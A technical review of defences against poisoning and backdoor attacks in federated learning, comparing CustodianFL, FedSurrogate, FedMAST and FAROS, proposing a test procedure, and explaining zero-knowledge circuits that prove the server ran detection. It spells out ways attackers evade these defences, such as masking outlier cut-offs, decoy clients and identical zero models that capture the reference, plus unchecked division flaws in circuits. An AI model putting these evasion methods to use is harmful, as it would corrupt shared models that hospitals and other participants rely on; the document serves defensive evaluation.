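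Here $N_{TP}$ is the number of malicious submissions removed, $N_{FP}$ the number of honest ones removed, and $N_{bad}$ the total number of malicious submissions. The ordinary version leaves out $N_{bad}$, so a detector that removed one malicious submission and no honest ones would get a perfect score even if it missed 399 other malicious submissions.

A perfect detector scores 400 / (400 + 0 + 400) = 0.5, the highest possible value. If it also removed 60 honest models, it would score 400/860, or 0.47. If it missed 60 attackers but removed no honest models, it would score 340/740, or 0.46. The measure is half of the F1 score, a common way of combining precision and recall, so readers can double it to compare it with other work. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the measure was exactly 0.5 for attackers who sent random weights.

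A short calculation shows why larger values of $\lambda$ did worse. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ clients are attackers at the same very large distance, and that the honest distances are small and similar. Each attacker then lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-k)(n-1)}{nk}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. The distance itself has dropped out of the formula, because moving the attackers farther away raises $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in proportion. Statisticians call this masking. For four attackers among ten clients, the value is 1.16.

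In an invented example, six honest clients have distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and four attackers all have a distance of 10. The mean is 4.6 and the standard deviation is 4.65. With $\lambda = 3$ the cut-off is 18.5, so the server keeps all four attackers. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the cut-off is 6.9, so the server removes only the four attackers. Even if the attackers all had a distance of a million, the server would still keep them with $\lambda = 3$.

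Equal distances are the best case for the defender, because four out of ten scores can't all lie more than 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, no matter how the scores are arranged. For a single outlier, the formula reduces to $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which the website Statistics By Jim gives as the largest possible score in a sample. With ten clients that is 2.85, so a cut-off at three standard deviations can never remove a client.

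The table applies this limit to ten clients, four of them malicious. The last two columns concern honest clients in a round without attackers.

| $\lambda$ | Most clients the rule can remove | Best possible PPV | Share of a normal distribution above the cut-off | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.50 | 31% | 70% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 16% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
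| 2.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Arithmetic therefore ruled out every value above 1 before the experiment began. A larger federation helps only a little. Eleven clients are just enough for a cut-off at three standard deviations to remove a single distant attacker, but that cut-off can never remove a whole group that makes up 10% or more of the clients, however large the federation.

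### The price of a low cut-off

Distant attackers raise the cut-off, which makes the server less likely to remove honest clients. Every round of the experiment contained attackers, so the experiment could not show how many honest clients the server removes at $\lambda = 0.5$ after a false alarm, when there are no attackers. If the honest distances are roughly normal, the server removes about 31% of honest clients in such a round. The theorem offers little reassurance, since its limit at this setting is 70%.

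The overall effect depends on how often false alarms occur. If each client independently has a 1% chance of causing one, the server discards about 3% of honest submissions with ten clients and about 20% with a hundred. A hospital whose updates are always long will have far more than its share of submissions discarded.

A consortium of ten that expects at most one attacker could choose $\lambda = 2$. A single distant attacker, which can score up to 2.85, would still exceed the cut-off, and the expected share of honest clients removed after a false alarm would fall from 31% to about 2%. But if there are two attackers at the same distance, each scores at most 1.90 and neither is removed. Choosing $\lambda$ sensibly therefore requires a guess at the number of attackers, which is the kind of prior knowledge that Han and colleagues object to Krum requiring.

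They use $\lambda = 2$ for label flipping, with one attacker among ten clients, and say this gives "a tighter boundary", but a larger $\lambda$ loosens the cut-off. With this setting, the server can remove at most one client per round, which limits the harm to honest clients but doesn't make a subtle attack easier to detect.

Even $\lambda = 0.5$ fails if one attacker acts as a decoy. Suppose one of the four attackers in the earlier example moves from a distance of 10 to 100. The mean becomes 13.6, the standard deviation 30.7 and the cut-off 28.9. The server removes the decoy and keeps the other three attackers, whose updates are still about ten times as long as the honest ones.

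Statisticians have long had better tests for several outliers. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes using the same kind of score to test for a single suspected outlier. For more than one, it recommends other methods, such as the generalized extreme studentized deviate test. In NIST's description of that test, the analyst removes the most extreme value, recomputes the mean and standard deviation, and repeats this up to a chosen number of times, with a separate critical value for each step.

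With a maximum of four outliers and the usual 5% significance level, this test finds all four attackers in the example, with or without the decoy. The first scores may be too low because of masking, but after three removals the last attacker scores 2.27, above the critical value of 2.02. Repeating CustodianFL's own rule at $\lambda = 0.5$ would wrongly remove the honest clients at 1.1 and 1.2 in the next pass after the attackers had gone.

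Another remedy is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normal data. In the example, the median is 1.15 and the scaled MAD is 0.44, so a cut-off three scaled MADs above the median is 2.48. This cut-off removes all four attackers and no honest client, and the decoy doesn't change it.

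### A first-round reference that four clients can capture

In round 0 the server estimates its reference with multi-Krum. The printed pseudocode sets the attacker count to half the clients. With ten clients, each model's score therefore counts only its three nearest neighbours, so four identical malicious models can supply four of the five models in the reference.

The following example is calculated, not measured. Suppose the honest models are nearly identical, and let $D$ be the distance between them and the malicious model. The reference model lies four-fifths of the way from the honest models to the malicious one, so the four attackers are at distance $0.2D$ from it and the six honest clients are at $0.8D$. The mean distance is $0.56D$ and the standard deviation is $0.31D$, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ the cut-off is about $0.71D$. The server removes all six honest clients, and the malicious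 model becomes the new global model.

The result is the same for any $D$ that is large compared with the differences among honest models. The attackers also don't need to coordinate, because four clients that each send an all-zero model will send identical models. The new global model is then all zeros, which is hard to repair because ordinary training barely changes the weights of a network that starts with every parameter at zero.

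Han and colleagues tested an attack with zero weights, but only with one malicious client among ten. A lone zero model has no identical neighbour, so multi-Krum gives it the worst score and builds the reference from honest models. The zero model's distance from the reference is then 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the server removes it. Several of their tests with 40% malicious clients used random weights, but separate random draws are far apart, so those attackers would not have formed an identical group.

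With ten clients, setting the attacker count to four instead of five would stop this attack, because each zero model's score would then have to include an honest neighbour and honest models would be selected instead. In general, identical models can capture the reference if they number at least one fewer than half the clients, such as 4 of 10, 9 of 20 or 49 of 100. Small consortia are the most exposed because capture takes a smaller share of their clients. In the variant for adaptive attackers, which rebuilds the reference every round, four identical models could capture it whenever the trigger check fires, not only at the start.

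### Replacing layers instead of discarding clients

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor defence that runs in every round and is designed to do less harm when it wrongly flags an honest client.

The server first finds the five layers in which clients' updates disagree most in direction, measured by the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) averaged over all pairs of clients. It then clusters the clients by their updates in those layers. The largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients, becomes the trusted group, and all other clients become suspects.

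A second stage corrects this grouping. The server computes an alignment score for each client, averages it over the rounds so far, and uses it to expel outliers from the trusted group and clear some suspects. The paper describes the score as high for honest clients, but its rules expel trusted clients with high scores and clear suspects with low ones, so anyone who reimplements this stage should check the direction of the score.

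For each remaining suspect, the server finds the most similar trusted client and copies that client's selected layers into the suspect's model. It keeps the suspect's other layers and gives the repaired model a weight of 0.3 in the average. Cleared suspects get a weight of 0.7, and trusted clients get 1. A wrongly accused hospital therefore keeps some influence on the shared model, whereas CustodianFL would give it none for that round.

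Abacha and colleagues tested the defence with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on four image datasets with uneven data. The attackers used a plain patch, a patch split among them, or Neurotoxin. The table compares the defence with FLAME, which clusters and clips updates and adds noise, on the two harder datasets. The results are averaged over the three attacks.

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 attack success (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 attack success (%) |
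|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.1 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 76.6 |
| FLAME | 83.3 | 1.8 | 56.8 | 0.3 |
| FedSurrogate | 87.7 | 1.8 | 66.7 | 0.2 |

Both defences stopped the backdoors, but FLAME lost more accuracy. It rejected 31 to 32% of honest clients, compared with 1 to 9% for FedSurrogate. FLAME's rate is close to five in 16, the rate expected if it keeps the smallest possible majority, 11 of the 20 clients.

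FedSurrogate's advantage may owe more to clearing wrongly flagged clients than to replacing layers. When Abacha and colleagues added its components one at a time, clearing these clients brought the largest gain in accuracy, 1.56 points. Three attacks that targeted particular layers or imitated honest updates succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, although one of them raised the share of honest clients rejected on CIFAR-10 to 16%.

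On CIFAR-10, the defence kept attack success below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, but attack success rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%. A likely reason is that the trusted cluster needs 11 of the 20 clients. With nine attackers there are only 11 honest clients, so if even one of them looks unusual, the rest cannot form a cluster of 11.

FedSurrogate also looks unsuitable against untargeted poisoning, which Abacha and colleagues did not test. The server keeps all of a suspect's layers except the selected five, and doesn't limit the size of the values in them. A client that sends enormous random numbers could therefore still damage the shared model, even at a weight of 0.3. Abacha and colleagues also report no results for the defence when there are no attackers.

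### Combining several signals

An attacker who knows that the server measures update length can keep its updates short. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, therefore measure many properties at once. Their defence, FedMAST, computes 22 features of each update, including its length, its direction relative to the others, and how its energy is divided among the layers. It standardises each feature with the median and scaled MAD, and combines the features into three scores:

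- The round score measures how far a client's features lie from those of the other clients in the same round.
- The pair score looks at pairs of features that an attacker would have trouble disguising together, such as the update's distance from its historical baseline and the size of the change in a late layer.
- The history score compares the client with updates that the server accepted in earlier rounds.

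The cut-off for each score is based on three scaled MADs above the median. The server normally rejects a client that exceeds at least two of the three cut-offs. It can also reject a client on a separate spectral score alone, which tracks small changes in the structure of the client's weight matrices over many rounds. In a suspicious round, the server also takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted models instead of their average.

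Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Each round drew ten clients, one to four of them attackers. They gave FedMAST statistics from 50 earlier rounds without attacks. Over the last 100 rounds, six backdoor attacks had average success rates between 0.9% and 2.6%, while main-task accuracy stayed at about 94 to 96%. A seventh attack, CovertLayers, which they designed to evade FedMAST, succeeded 1% of the time.

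The table shows the percentage of malicious updates that each score would have flagged on its own. LGA makes each layer of a malicious update point in nearly the same direction as honest updates. BC-Layers poisons only the layers that a backdoor needs, and 3DFed coordinates several attackers and uses decoy models.

| Attack | Round | Pair | History | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 86.5 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 64.5 |
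| Neurotoxin | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 74.5 |
| BC-Layers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 |
| LGA | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 89.0 |
| Distributed backdoor | 95.6 | 77.9 | 95.4 | 34.6 |
| 3DFed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CovertLayers | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 51.5 |

The first three scores come from the same 22 features and mostly succeed or fail together, so a vote among them is weaker evidence than a vote among independent tests. The spectral score adds the most. Without it, LGA's success rate rose from 1.2% to 24%.

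FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates in the six main experiments, disproportionately from a few clients. Five clients made up 6.5% of honest appearances but received a third of the mistaken rejections, and the server rejected them in 69% of those appearances. In the LGA experiment, the five most often rejected clients had a mix of labels similar to other clients', so a server could not have used label mix to identify them beforehand. Overall accuracy barely changed, but a general test set may not show what the model fails to learn when a client such as a children's hospital remains in the consortium but contributes almost nothing.

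With LGA, attack success was about 1% with one or two attackers among the ten clients, 3% with three and 8% with five. In a separate run without stored history, the server accepted the attacker's update in both warm-up rounds, and attack success reached about 20% before FedMAST began rejecting every malicious update. This early weakness is much less severe than a captured reference model in CustodianFL.

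The results do not show whether FedMAST or FedSurrogate is better, because the two papers used different test setups. Both tested FLAME against a distributed backdoor on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in Abacha and colleagues' tests, where attackers made up 20% of the clients in each round, and 90% of the time in Subramanian and colleagues' tests, where they made up 40%. FedMAST has to recognise the same client from round to round, which is easy among hospitals but much harder among phones, where an attacker could return under a new identity.

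## Testing the defence: attack-free runs, crude attacks and attackers who know the rule

FLAME's conflicting results show that a defence's success rate means little without the details of the test. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the experiments in 50 papers on federated learning defences and found six common weaknesses.

| Weakness | Share of the 50 papers | Effect on the results |
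|---|---|---|
| Easy data | about 30% relied on MNIST | attacks do little damage, with or without a defence |
| Evenly distributed data | about 50% | honest updates lie close together, so malicious ones stand out |
| Slow training | about 40% used one training step per round | attackers get more rounds in which to do damage |
| Small groups of clients | 76% had no test in the cross-device setting | defences that need every client in every round look practical |
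| Simple attacks | about 40% | the defence meets only attackers who are easy to spot |
| Global accuracy only | 96% | losses for particular clients stay hidden |

Khan and colleagues write in their abstract that 30% of papers used only MNIST, but it is unclear from the body of the paper whether those papers also used other data.

### Three defences under harder tests

Khan and colleagues re-tested trimmed mean, FLDetector and a third defence, FedRecover, usually with a fifth of the clients malicious. Their main attack was the Fang attack, which they call Stat-Opt.

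With trimmed mean on MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy by less than 1%, though the paper elsewhere reports a fall from 98% to 96%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by up to 50%. The paper also tested Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with the data split more and more unevenly among the clients. Without an attack, accuracy fell only from 88% to 86% as the split became more uneven. Under attack, it fell from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack that adjusts its step to the data in every round brought it down to 51%.

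FLDetector caught every attacker and flagged no honest clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even after Khan and colleagues added slight noise to the images or labels. On FEMNIST it flagged no clients at all, so it missed every attacker, and its lack of false positives there doesn't show that it can recognise honest clients.

FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. The server stores every client's updates during training. After the attackers are identified, the server repeats the training without them and estimates most of the honest updates from the stored ones, so the clients do less work. On MNIST, the attack had cut accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, it was 11 and 19 points short of full recovery. In one comparison, FedRecover reached about 76%, while retraining from scratch with the honest clients reached about 80% for the same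 amount of communication. Retraining also needs no stored updates, which took up about 200 GB in one MNIST run.

Khan and colleagues also found a setting in which plain averaging resisted attack without an added defence. They trained a language model on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round. Stat-Opt did serious damage when 20% of the users were malicious, but an attacker would need about 60,000 devices to reach that share. They saw no effect when less than 5% were malicious, although the threshold is given as 2% elsewhere in the paper. These results apply only to sabotage, because model replacement can plant a backdoor with a far smaller share of the clients.

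### A test procedure

A defender can avoid most of these weaknesses by running five kinds of test, from the easiest to the hardest. For each one, the defender needs to compare runs with the defence on and off, using the same clients and data, and repeat them several times with different random starting points.

| Step | Attackers | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | accuracy against plain averaging; share of rounds in which the trigger fires; how often the server removes each client |
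| 2 | random weights, zero weights, sign flipping | attacked rounds that the trigger misses; malicious and honest clients removed; accuracy |
| 3 | attacks within the honest spread, such as "A Little Is Enough" and Min-Max | the same, for several degrees of uneven data |
| 4 | backdoors | attack success rate during the attack and after it stops; accuracy |
| 5 | attackers who know the rule and its settings | the damage they do, as well as how many of them pass |

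**Attack-free training.** Zhao and colleagues tested ProtegoFed, their defence for language models, without poisoned data and found that it lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

Accuracy in attack-free runs does not show how often a triggered defence raises false alarms. When the trigger does not fire, the server produces exactly the model that plain averaging would have produced. Good accuracy may therefore mean that the trigger seldom fired, or that it fired often but the removals did little harm. Counting the false alarms distinguishes the two cases, but it takes many rounds. If the trigger never fires in 100 attack-free rounds, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% confidence limit for independent rounds. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attack-free rounds without a false alarm.

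A single run also cannot establish that a defence lowers accuracy by one point. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Abacha and colleagues, plain averaging reached 89.2% accuracy without attackers and 90.3% with them. The difference could be due to chance, or to malicious clients training for five passes per round while honest ones trained for two.

Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on some classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 examples from every class but one and trained with trimmed mean. Without an attack, overall accuracy was 68%, close to the 71% with balanced data, but the average of the ten per-class accuracies was only 52%. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% with balanced data, so the model looked more robust, but the per-class average had fallen to 27%. In a hospital consortium, overall accuracy could hide poor performance on a rare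 disease.

**Crude attacks.** The run without a defence matters most here, because if the attack fails against plain averaging, a good result with the defence doesn't show that the defence works. The number of attackers should go from one up to the largest share that the defence claims to tolerate. In some tests, several attackers should send identical models, since these can dominate a reference that the server builds with multi-Krum.

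**Attacks within the honest spread.** A test with evenly distributed data understates these attacks, as the FLPoison results for Min-Max showed.

**Backdoors.** Uneven data can also make a backdoor defence fail. Abacha and colleagues ran the same three backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with even and uneven data. AlignIns, one of the defences they tested, compares the directions and signs of the clients' updates.

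| Defence | Attack success, even data (%) | Attack success, uneven data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| FoolsGold | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| AlignIns | 0.3 | 60.7 |
| FLAME | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| FedSurrogate | 0.4 | 1.8 |

On even data, the four defences look equally good. The choice of dataset can matter as much as how even the data is. With uneven data, backdoors succeeded against FoolsGold 3% of the time on MNIST and 97% of the time on Fashion-MNIST.

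The tester should also measure how often a model trained without attackers gives the attacker's answer, because ordinary errors produce some apparent successes. The test needs at least one attack that is confined to a single round and followed by honest training, to show whether the backdoor lasts. If attackers split a trigger pattern among themselves, the test should include the separate pieces as well as the whole pattern.

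**Attackers who know the rule.** Khan and colleagues built an attack for adversaries who know how FLDetector works. FLDetector predicts each client's next update and flags clients whose updates stray from the prediction. The attackers compute the same prediction and limit their deviation from it to about the server's average prediction error across all clients. When 20% of clients were attackers and training used ordinary FedAvg, FLDetector missed every attacker on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10 it missed two-thirds of them and removed 17% of the honest clients.

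These figures measure evasion, but an attacker who passes the check may barely change the model, so the tester also needs the resulting accuracy or attack success rate. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the damage to the model for seven defences on CIFAR-10, all of which failed against one to four fully informed attackers among 20 clients.

### CustodianFL's experiments

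Han and colleagues used their first three experiments to choose the layer, the similarity threshold and the removal cut-off. Experiments 4 to 12 test the defence as a whole. Where the paper does not state a setting for an experiment, the table lists the paper's default.

| Experiment | Attack | Model and data | Clients | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | random weights | convolutional network, FEMNIST | 10 | 20%, 40% |
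| 5 | random weights | convolutional network, FEMNIST | 10, 40, 70, 100 | 40% |
| 6 | random weights; zero weights | convolutional network, FEMNIST | 10 | 10% |
| 7 | label flipping; model replacement | convolutional network, FEMNIST | 10 | 10% |
| 8 | unnamed, in 10, 40, 70 or 100 rounds | convolutional network, FEMNIST | 10 | not stated |
| 9 | random weights | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10; ResNet-56, CIFAR-100; recurrent network, Shakespeare | 10 | not stated |
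| 10 | "adaptive" | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 10, 30 | 40% |
| 11 | "adaptive" | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100; recurrent network, Shakespeare | 10 | 40% |
| 12 | "adaptive", in 40 of 100 rounds | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10; ResNet-50, CIFAR-100; recurrent network, Shakespeare | 10 | 40% |

Han and colleagues compared their defence with multi-Krum, FoolsGold, RFA, Bucketing and trimmed mean. They plot test accuracy as curves and, in the text, generally describe their defence's accuracy as close to that of a run without attackers and better than that of the other five methods.

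The experiments support one claim well, that CustodianFL copes with clients that send random weights. This held with 10 to 100 clients, with up to 40% of them malicious, and on both text and images. The evidence on zero weights is much weaker, because only one client in ten sent them.

No experiment directly measures whether the defence spares honest clients when nobody attacks, which is the main reason for having a trigger. The "benign" baseline in experiment 6 had both the attack and the defence switched off, so it shows only what plain averaging achieves. Experiment 4 includes a case with only honest clients, but Han and colleagues do not specify whether the defence was on. They also report no count of false alarms, though they could easily have made one in experiment 8, where a run with 10 attacked rounds out of 100 has 90 clean ones.

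Han and colleagues also did not name any attack whose updates stay within the spread of honest ones, although they cite "A Little Is Enough". Label flipping comes closest, because it produces updates of fairly ordinary length. But they gave that attack its own cut-off, which an operator could not do without knowing in advance which attack to expect.

For backdoors, experiment 7 reports test accuracy but not attack success rate, so how often the backdoor worked is unknown. A model can have near-normal accuracy and still contain a working backdoor. Accuracy under the rival defences ended up farther from normal than under CustodianFL, which suggests that the model replacement attack also damaged the model's performance on its main task. If so, the experiment tested how well CustodianFL protects accuracy against a kind of sabotage.

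The choice of baselines favours CustodianFL. As in FedSecurity, multi-Krum discarded half the models even when only one client in ten was malicious. The paper's comparison table lists five backdoor defences, including FLAME and DeepSight, but the experiments include none of them.

An earlier version of the paper reports a test on real hardware. Twenty small devices without graphics processors trained a simple classifier on MNIST for ten rounds in 221 seconds. Five of the devices were malicious and sent random weights. This test does include a run with the attack and no defence, and it shows that the system works over an ordinary network. However, MNIST is the easiest dataset in Khan and colleagues' list, and sending random weights is one of the easiest attacks.

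By that list, CustodianFL's main experiments do well on data and training because they use uneven data, datasets harder than MNIST, some text and several training steps per round. Their attacks and measures are weaker.

### The version for adaptive attackers

An attacker can check its submission against the standard version of CustodianFL before sending it. The server broadcasts the previous global model, which is also the reference model, and the attacker knows what it sent in earlier rounds. It can therefore calculate both of its similarity scores and has to guess only the threshold.

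Han and colleagues offer a second version that makes this harder. After the first round, it works as follows:

1. The server clips the local models to a randomly selected length.
2. It applies multi-Krum to the clipped models and averages half of them into a fresh reference model.
3. It calculates each client's cosine similarity to this reference. If any score is below $\gamma$, it starts the removal step.
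4. In the removal step, it measures each client's distance from the same reference and removes those above $\mu + \lambda\sigma$.

The fresh reference depends on the models the other clients send in the same round, so an attacker who cannot see those models has to estimate it. A poisoned global model from an earlier round no longer serves as the standard. The server also compares the parameters of every layer instead of just one. In the convolutional network, that is 151 times as many numbers, and the published proof times cover only the one-layer version.

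Clipping only limits how far one very long model can shift the reference. It does not change a client's score against a given reference, because cosine similarity ignores length. Han and colleagues do not specify how the server chooses the random length.

The algorithms as written also need repair before anyone can use them. In round 0, the trigger check returns "true" before calculating the reference that the removal step needs. According to the accompanying text, the estimated model plays no part in removing clients, but the algorithm uses it to score every client for removal.

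Experiments 10 to 12 test this version, and Han and colleagues report accuracy close to normal in all of them. However, they do not define the attack when describing the experiments. The only study they cite on adaptive attackers in their threat model is about gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from gradients and does not poison the model. Without knowing what the attackers saw, what they tried to maximise and which limits they respected, a reader cannot tell whether they were any harder to catch than clients sending random weights.

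A convincing test would give the attackers the algorithm and its settings. They would train a backdoor while keeping their estimated similarity above $\gamma$ and their distance close to that of an ordinary honest client, much as in constrain-and-scale. The test should also include a distant decoy and a group of identical models, since both would probably work given the arithmetic of the removal step.

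### FAROS and a test with 200 clients

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, tested a backdoor defence in a larger population of 200 clients with uneven data, 20 of which took part in each round. Their server first magnifies the largest changes in each update, more strongly when the updates point in similar directions, because a stealthy attack would then be harder to see. It then finds a core group of clients whose updates most resemble everyone else's, and averages the updates of a chosen number of clients closest to the centre of that group.

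The table gives attack success rates (%) on CIFAR-10 and on the digits in EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST. The edge-case attack also keeps the malicious model close to the global one. Weak-DP clips updates and adds noise, and Scope is the 2025 defence that FAROS builds on.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, model replacement | CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10, edge-case | EMNIST, model replacement | EMNIST, constrain-and-scale | EMNIST, edge-case |
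|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.2 | 13.9 | 63.7 | 95.7 | 53.2 | 88.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.9 | 26.8 | 56.7 | 35.9 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| Weak-DP | 19.1 | 24.6 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 51.5 | 85.0 |
| Scope | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 16.1 |
| FAROS | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

Main-task accuracy with FAROS was at most 2.3 points below plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on EMNIST. Multi-Krum stopped model replacement on CIFAR-10 but made constrain-and-scale more successful than with no defence, a contrast that a test with only one backdoor attack would have missed.

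These results cover the backdoor step far better than CustodianFL's do, but they have other gaps. Hu and colleagues do not state what share of clients are attackers, and they refer readers to the Scope paper for missing settings. One of their design goals is to match the accuracy of plain averaging when there is no attack, but they report no attack-free run. Such a run would matter here because a server that averages a fixed number of clients discards the same number of updates whether or not anyone is attacking.

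The exact size of FAROS's lead is also uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The constrain-and-scale attack's success rate against multi-Krum is 46.76% in the text but 26.76% in the table. For FAROS under the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, the rate is 4.67% in the text and 2.67% in the table. A separate table, which tests the components one at a time, gives 4.42% for FAROS and 6.02% for Scope under the same attack. All three rates for FAROS are lower than Scope's, but they vary by about as much as its lead. Each of FAROS's two components did worse than Scope under that attack when used alone.

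The tests by Abacha and colleagues are more informative about low attacker shares. FedSurrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9% with 10% of the clients malicious and 85.1% with 35%. When the number of clients rose from 20 to 100, with 20% malicious throughout, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 77.4%. Most of that loss came from dividing the data among more clients, since plain averaging without attackers fell from 89.2% to 80.0% over the same range. Even the 10% share means two attackers among 20 clients in every round, which is plausible for a consortium but very high for a population of phones.

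### A checklist for reading a defence paper

1. Is there a run with the defence on and no attackers? A baseline labelled "benign" may have the defence off.
2. How many malicious clients took part in each round, and out of how many? When the server draws clients at random, the share in the whole population does not settle this.
3. Does a run without a defence show that the attack does harm?
4. Did the researchers use uneven data and at least one dataset harder than MNIST?
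5. Do the backdoor results include attack success rates, and on which inputs?
6. What did the adaptive attackers know, what did they try to achieve, and did they target this particular defence?
7. Which honest clients did the server remove, and did it keep removing the same ones?
8. Did the researchers use one group of settings for all attacks, and could an operator choose those settings beforehand?
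9. Do the rival defences have sensible settings, and do they include any designed for the same attack?
10. Is the reported advantage larger than the variation between repeated runs, and do the text and tables agree?

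## Proving that the server ran the detection: from algorithm to zero-knowledge proof

Even a well-tested defence doesn't protect clients in a round where the server skips it, so CustodianFL has the server, as prover, give the clients a zero-knowledge proof that it carried out the detection steps. The secret inputs, called the witness, include the client models and the detection thresholds. A programmer must first rewrite the trigger check and the removal step as arithmetic that a proof system accepts. A mistake in this step can let a dishonest server prove a false result.

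### Real numbers in a finite field

The proof system works on an arithmetic circuit, a computation written as additions and multiplications in a finite field. The field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is prime, and results wrap round at $p$. With $p = 97$, for example, 60 + 50 = 13, and −1 is the same number as 96. Dividing by 7 means multiplying by 14, because 7 × 14 = 98, which wraps to 1. Han and colleagues write their circuits in Circom, a language made for writing arithmetic circuits. Its default prime, printed in full on the programming tutorial site RareSkills, has 254 bits and is about 2.2 × 10⁷⁶.

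Groth, in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (2016), describes a circuit as a list of $n$ equations over the values $a_1, \dots, a_m$, with $a_0 = 1$:

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i u_{i,q}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i v_{i,q}\Big) = \sum_i a_i w_{i,q}$$

The constants $u$, $v$ and $w$ encode the computation. Each equation multiplies two sums, so additions need no extra equations, and the size of a circuit is essentially its number of multiplications, or gates.

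Model parameters are real numbers, so the server first multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds to integers. With a scale of 1,000, client A's local model from the first example, (1.2, 1.9), becomes (1200, 1900), and the global model, (1.0, 2.0), becomes (1000, 2000). Their inner product is 1200 × 1000 + 1900 × 2000 = 5,000,000. This represents 5.0, because the product of two scaled numbers has a scale of 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000. A negative parameter such as −0.1 becomes $p - 100$.

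The scale must be small enough that no total wraps round at $p$, but this limit is easy to meet. If every encoded parameter fits in 40 bits, an inner product over 7,936 of them fits in 93. Choosing too coarse a scale is the more likely mistake, since rounding can push a client across a threshold. The server must also base its decision on the rounded numbers, or the proof may cover a different decision from the one the server made. Han and colleagues do the conversion in JavaScript outside the circuit, so their proof starts from the whole numbers.

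### Comparisons, division and square roots

A circuit compares two numbers by splitting them into bits. RareSkills' *Introduction to ZK Circuits with Circom* shows how to split a four-bit number $x$. The circuit checks that $x = b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 + 8b_3$ and that $b(b-1) = 0$ for each bit, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. To compare two four-bit numbers $a$ and $b$, it can split $a + 16 - b$ into five bits. The top bit is 1 exactly when $a \ge b$. For $a = 5$ and $b = 7$, the result is 14, or 01110 in binary, and the top bit is 0 because 5 is smaller. Comparing two 64-bit numbers this way takes about 65 gates.

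For division, the server computes the quotient $q$ and the remainder $r$ beforehand, and the circuit checks that $a = bq + r$. For example, dividing 12 by 7 gives 12 = 7 × 1 + 5. As RareSkills points out, $q = 0$ and $r = 12$ also satisfy the equation, so the circuit must check that the remainder is smaller than 7. In a finite field, some false answers still pass both checks. With $p = 97$, $q = 71$ and $r = 0$ pass because 7 × 71 = 497, which equals 12 modulo 97. One remedy in *Ensuring Correct Integer Division in Circom* (thogiti, 2025) is to constrain the quotient as well.

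Programmers sometimes forget these range checks. Zellic's *Unconstrained arithmetic operations*, from a security audit of the software Brevis, reports a critical flaw in which a division was checked only with $a = bq + r$. Ordinary tests miss this flaw because an honest server's proofs still verify, so the tester has to supply false quotients and confirm that the circuit rejects them. Han and colleagues describe the quotient-and-remainder method but do not mention range checks.

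The removal step also needs square roots, for the distances and for their standard deviation. Here again the server supplies an answer $x$ for the circuit to check. Testing whether $x^2 = y$ would not work, because a number may have no square root in the field, or only a meaningless one. With $p = 97$, the number 5 has no root, and the roots of 50 are 27 and 70. Han and colleagues instead check that

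$$x^2 \le y \le (x+1)^2$$

For $y = 50$, the answer $x = 7$ passes because 49 ≤ 50 ≤ 64. 6 fails because 7² = 49 is less than 50, and 8 fails because 8² = 64 is more than 50. The check takes two multiplications and two comparisons.

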